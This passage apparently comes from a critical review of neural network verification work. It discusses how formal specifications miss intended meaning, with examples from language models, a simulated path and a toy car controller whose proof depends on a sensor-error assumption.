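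In practice, specifications limit the requirement to small regions around the training examples, because there is no precise definition of a realistic image either. Language has a similar problem. In safeNLP, the network receives each sentence as 30 numbers, and a proof about a region of such numbers is useful only if one knows which sentences fall inside it. Whether a chatbot's medical advice is misleading depends on the facts and on how the reader will interpret it, and neither appears in the network's inputs or outputs.

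A formula can also be correct but fail to capture what was intended. The Edinburgh group's simulated path, for example, satisfied "stay out of the disc" by jumping over it. The requirement in the car example, which the paper calls a toy, is similarly narrow. The car needn't reach a destination or avoid other traffic to meet it, and the rule $c = s' - 2s$ satisfies it perfectly without a neural network.

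To address the wider problem, the paper proposes designing systems so that the critical properties are ones people can formalise, such as staying on the road or avoiding collisions, and letting the network optimise everything else. This is a good answer for machines whose dangers can be described in terms of position, speed and force. It is much less convincing for a language model, where the harm is often in the meaning of the text. Measuring satisfaction in degrees, as pQLL does, doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide what to measure.

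Perception remains a weak point even in proofs about machines. The proof about the car assumes that the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. If a camera and a second neural network supply the position, someone has to justify that assumption without a formula for what the camera should see. *Vehicle* cites work on statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors. Such guarantees can show that large errors are rare, but the car's proof requires that they never happen. If the camera takes ten readings a second and 0.1% of them are wrong by more than 0.25 metres, the assumption fails about once every 100 seconds.
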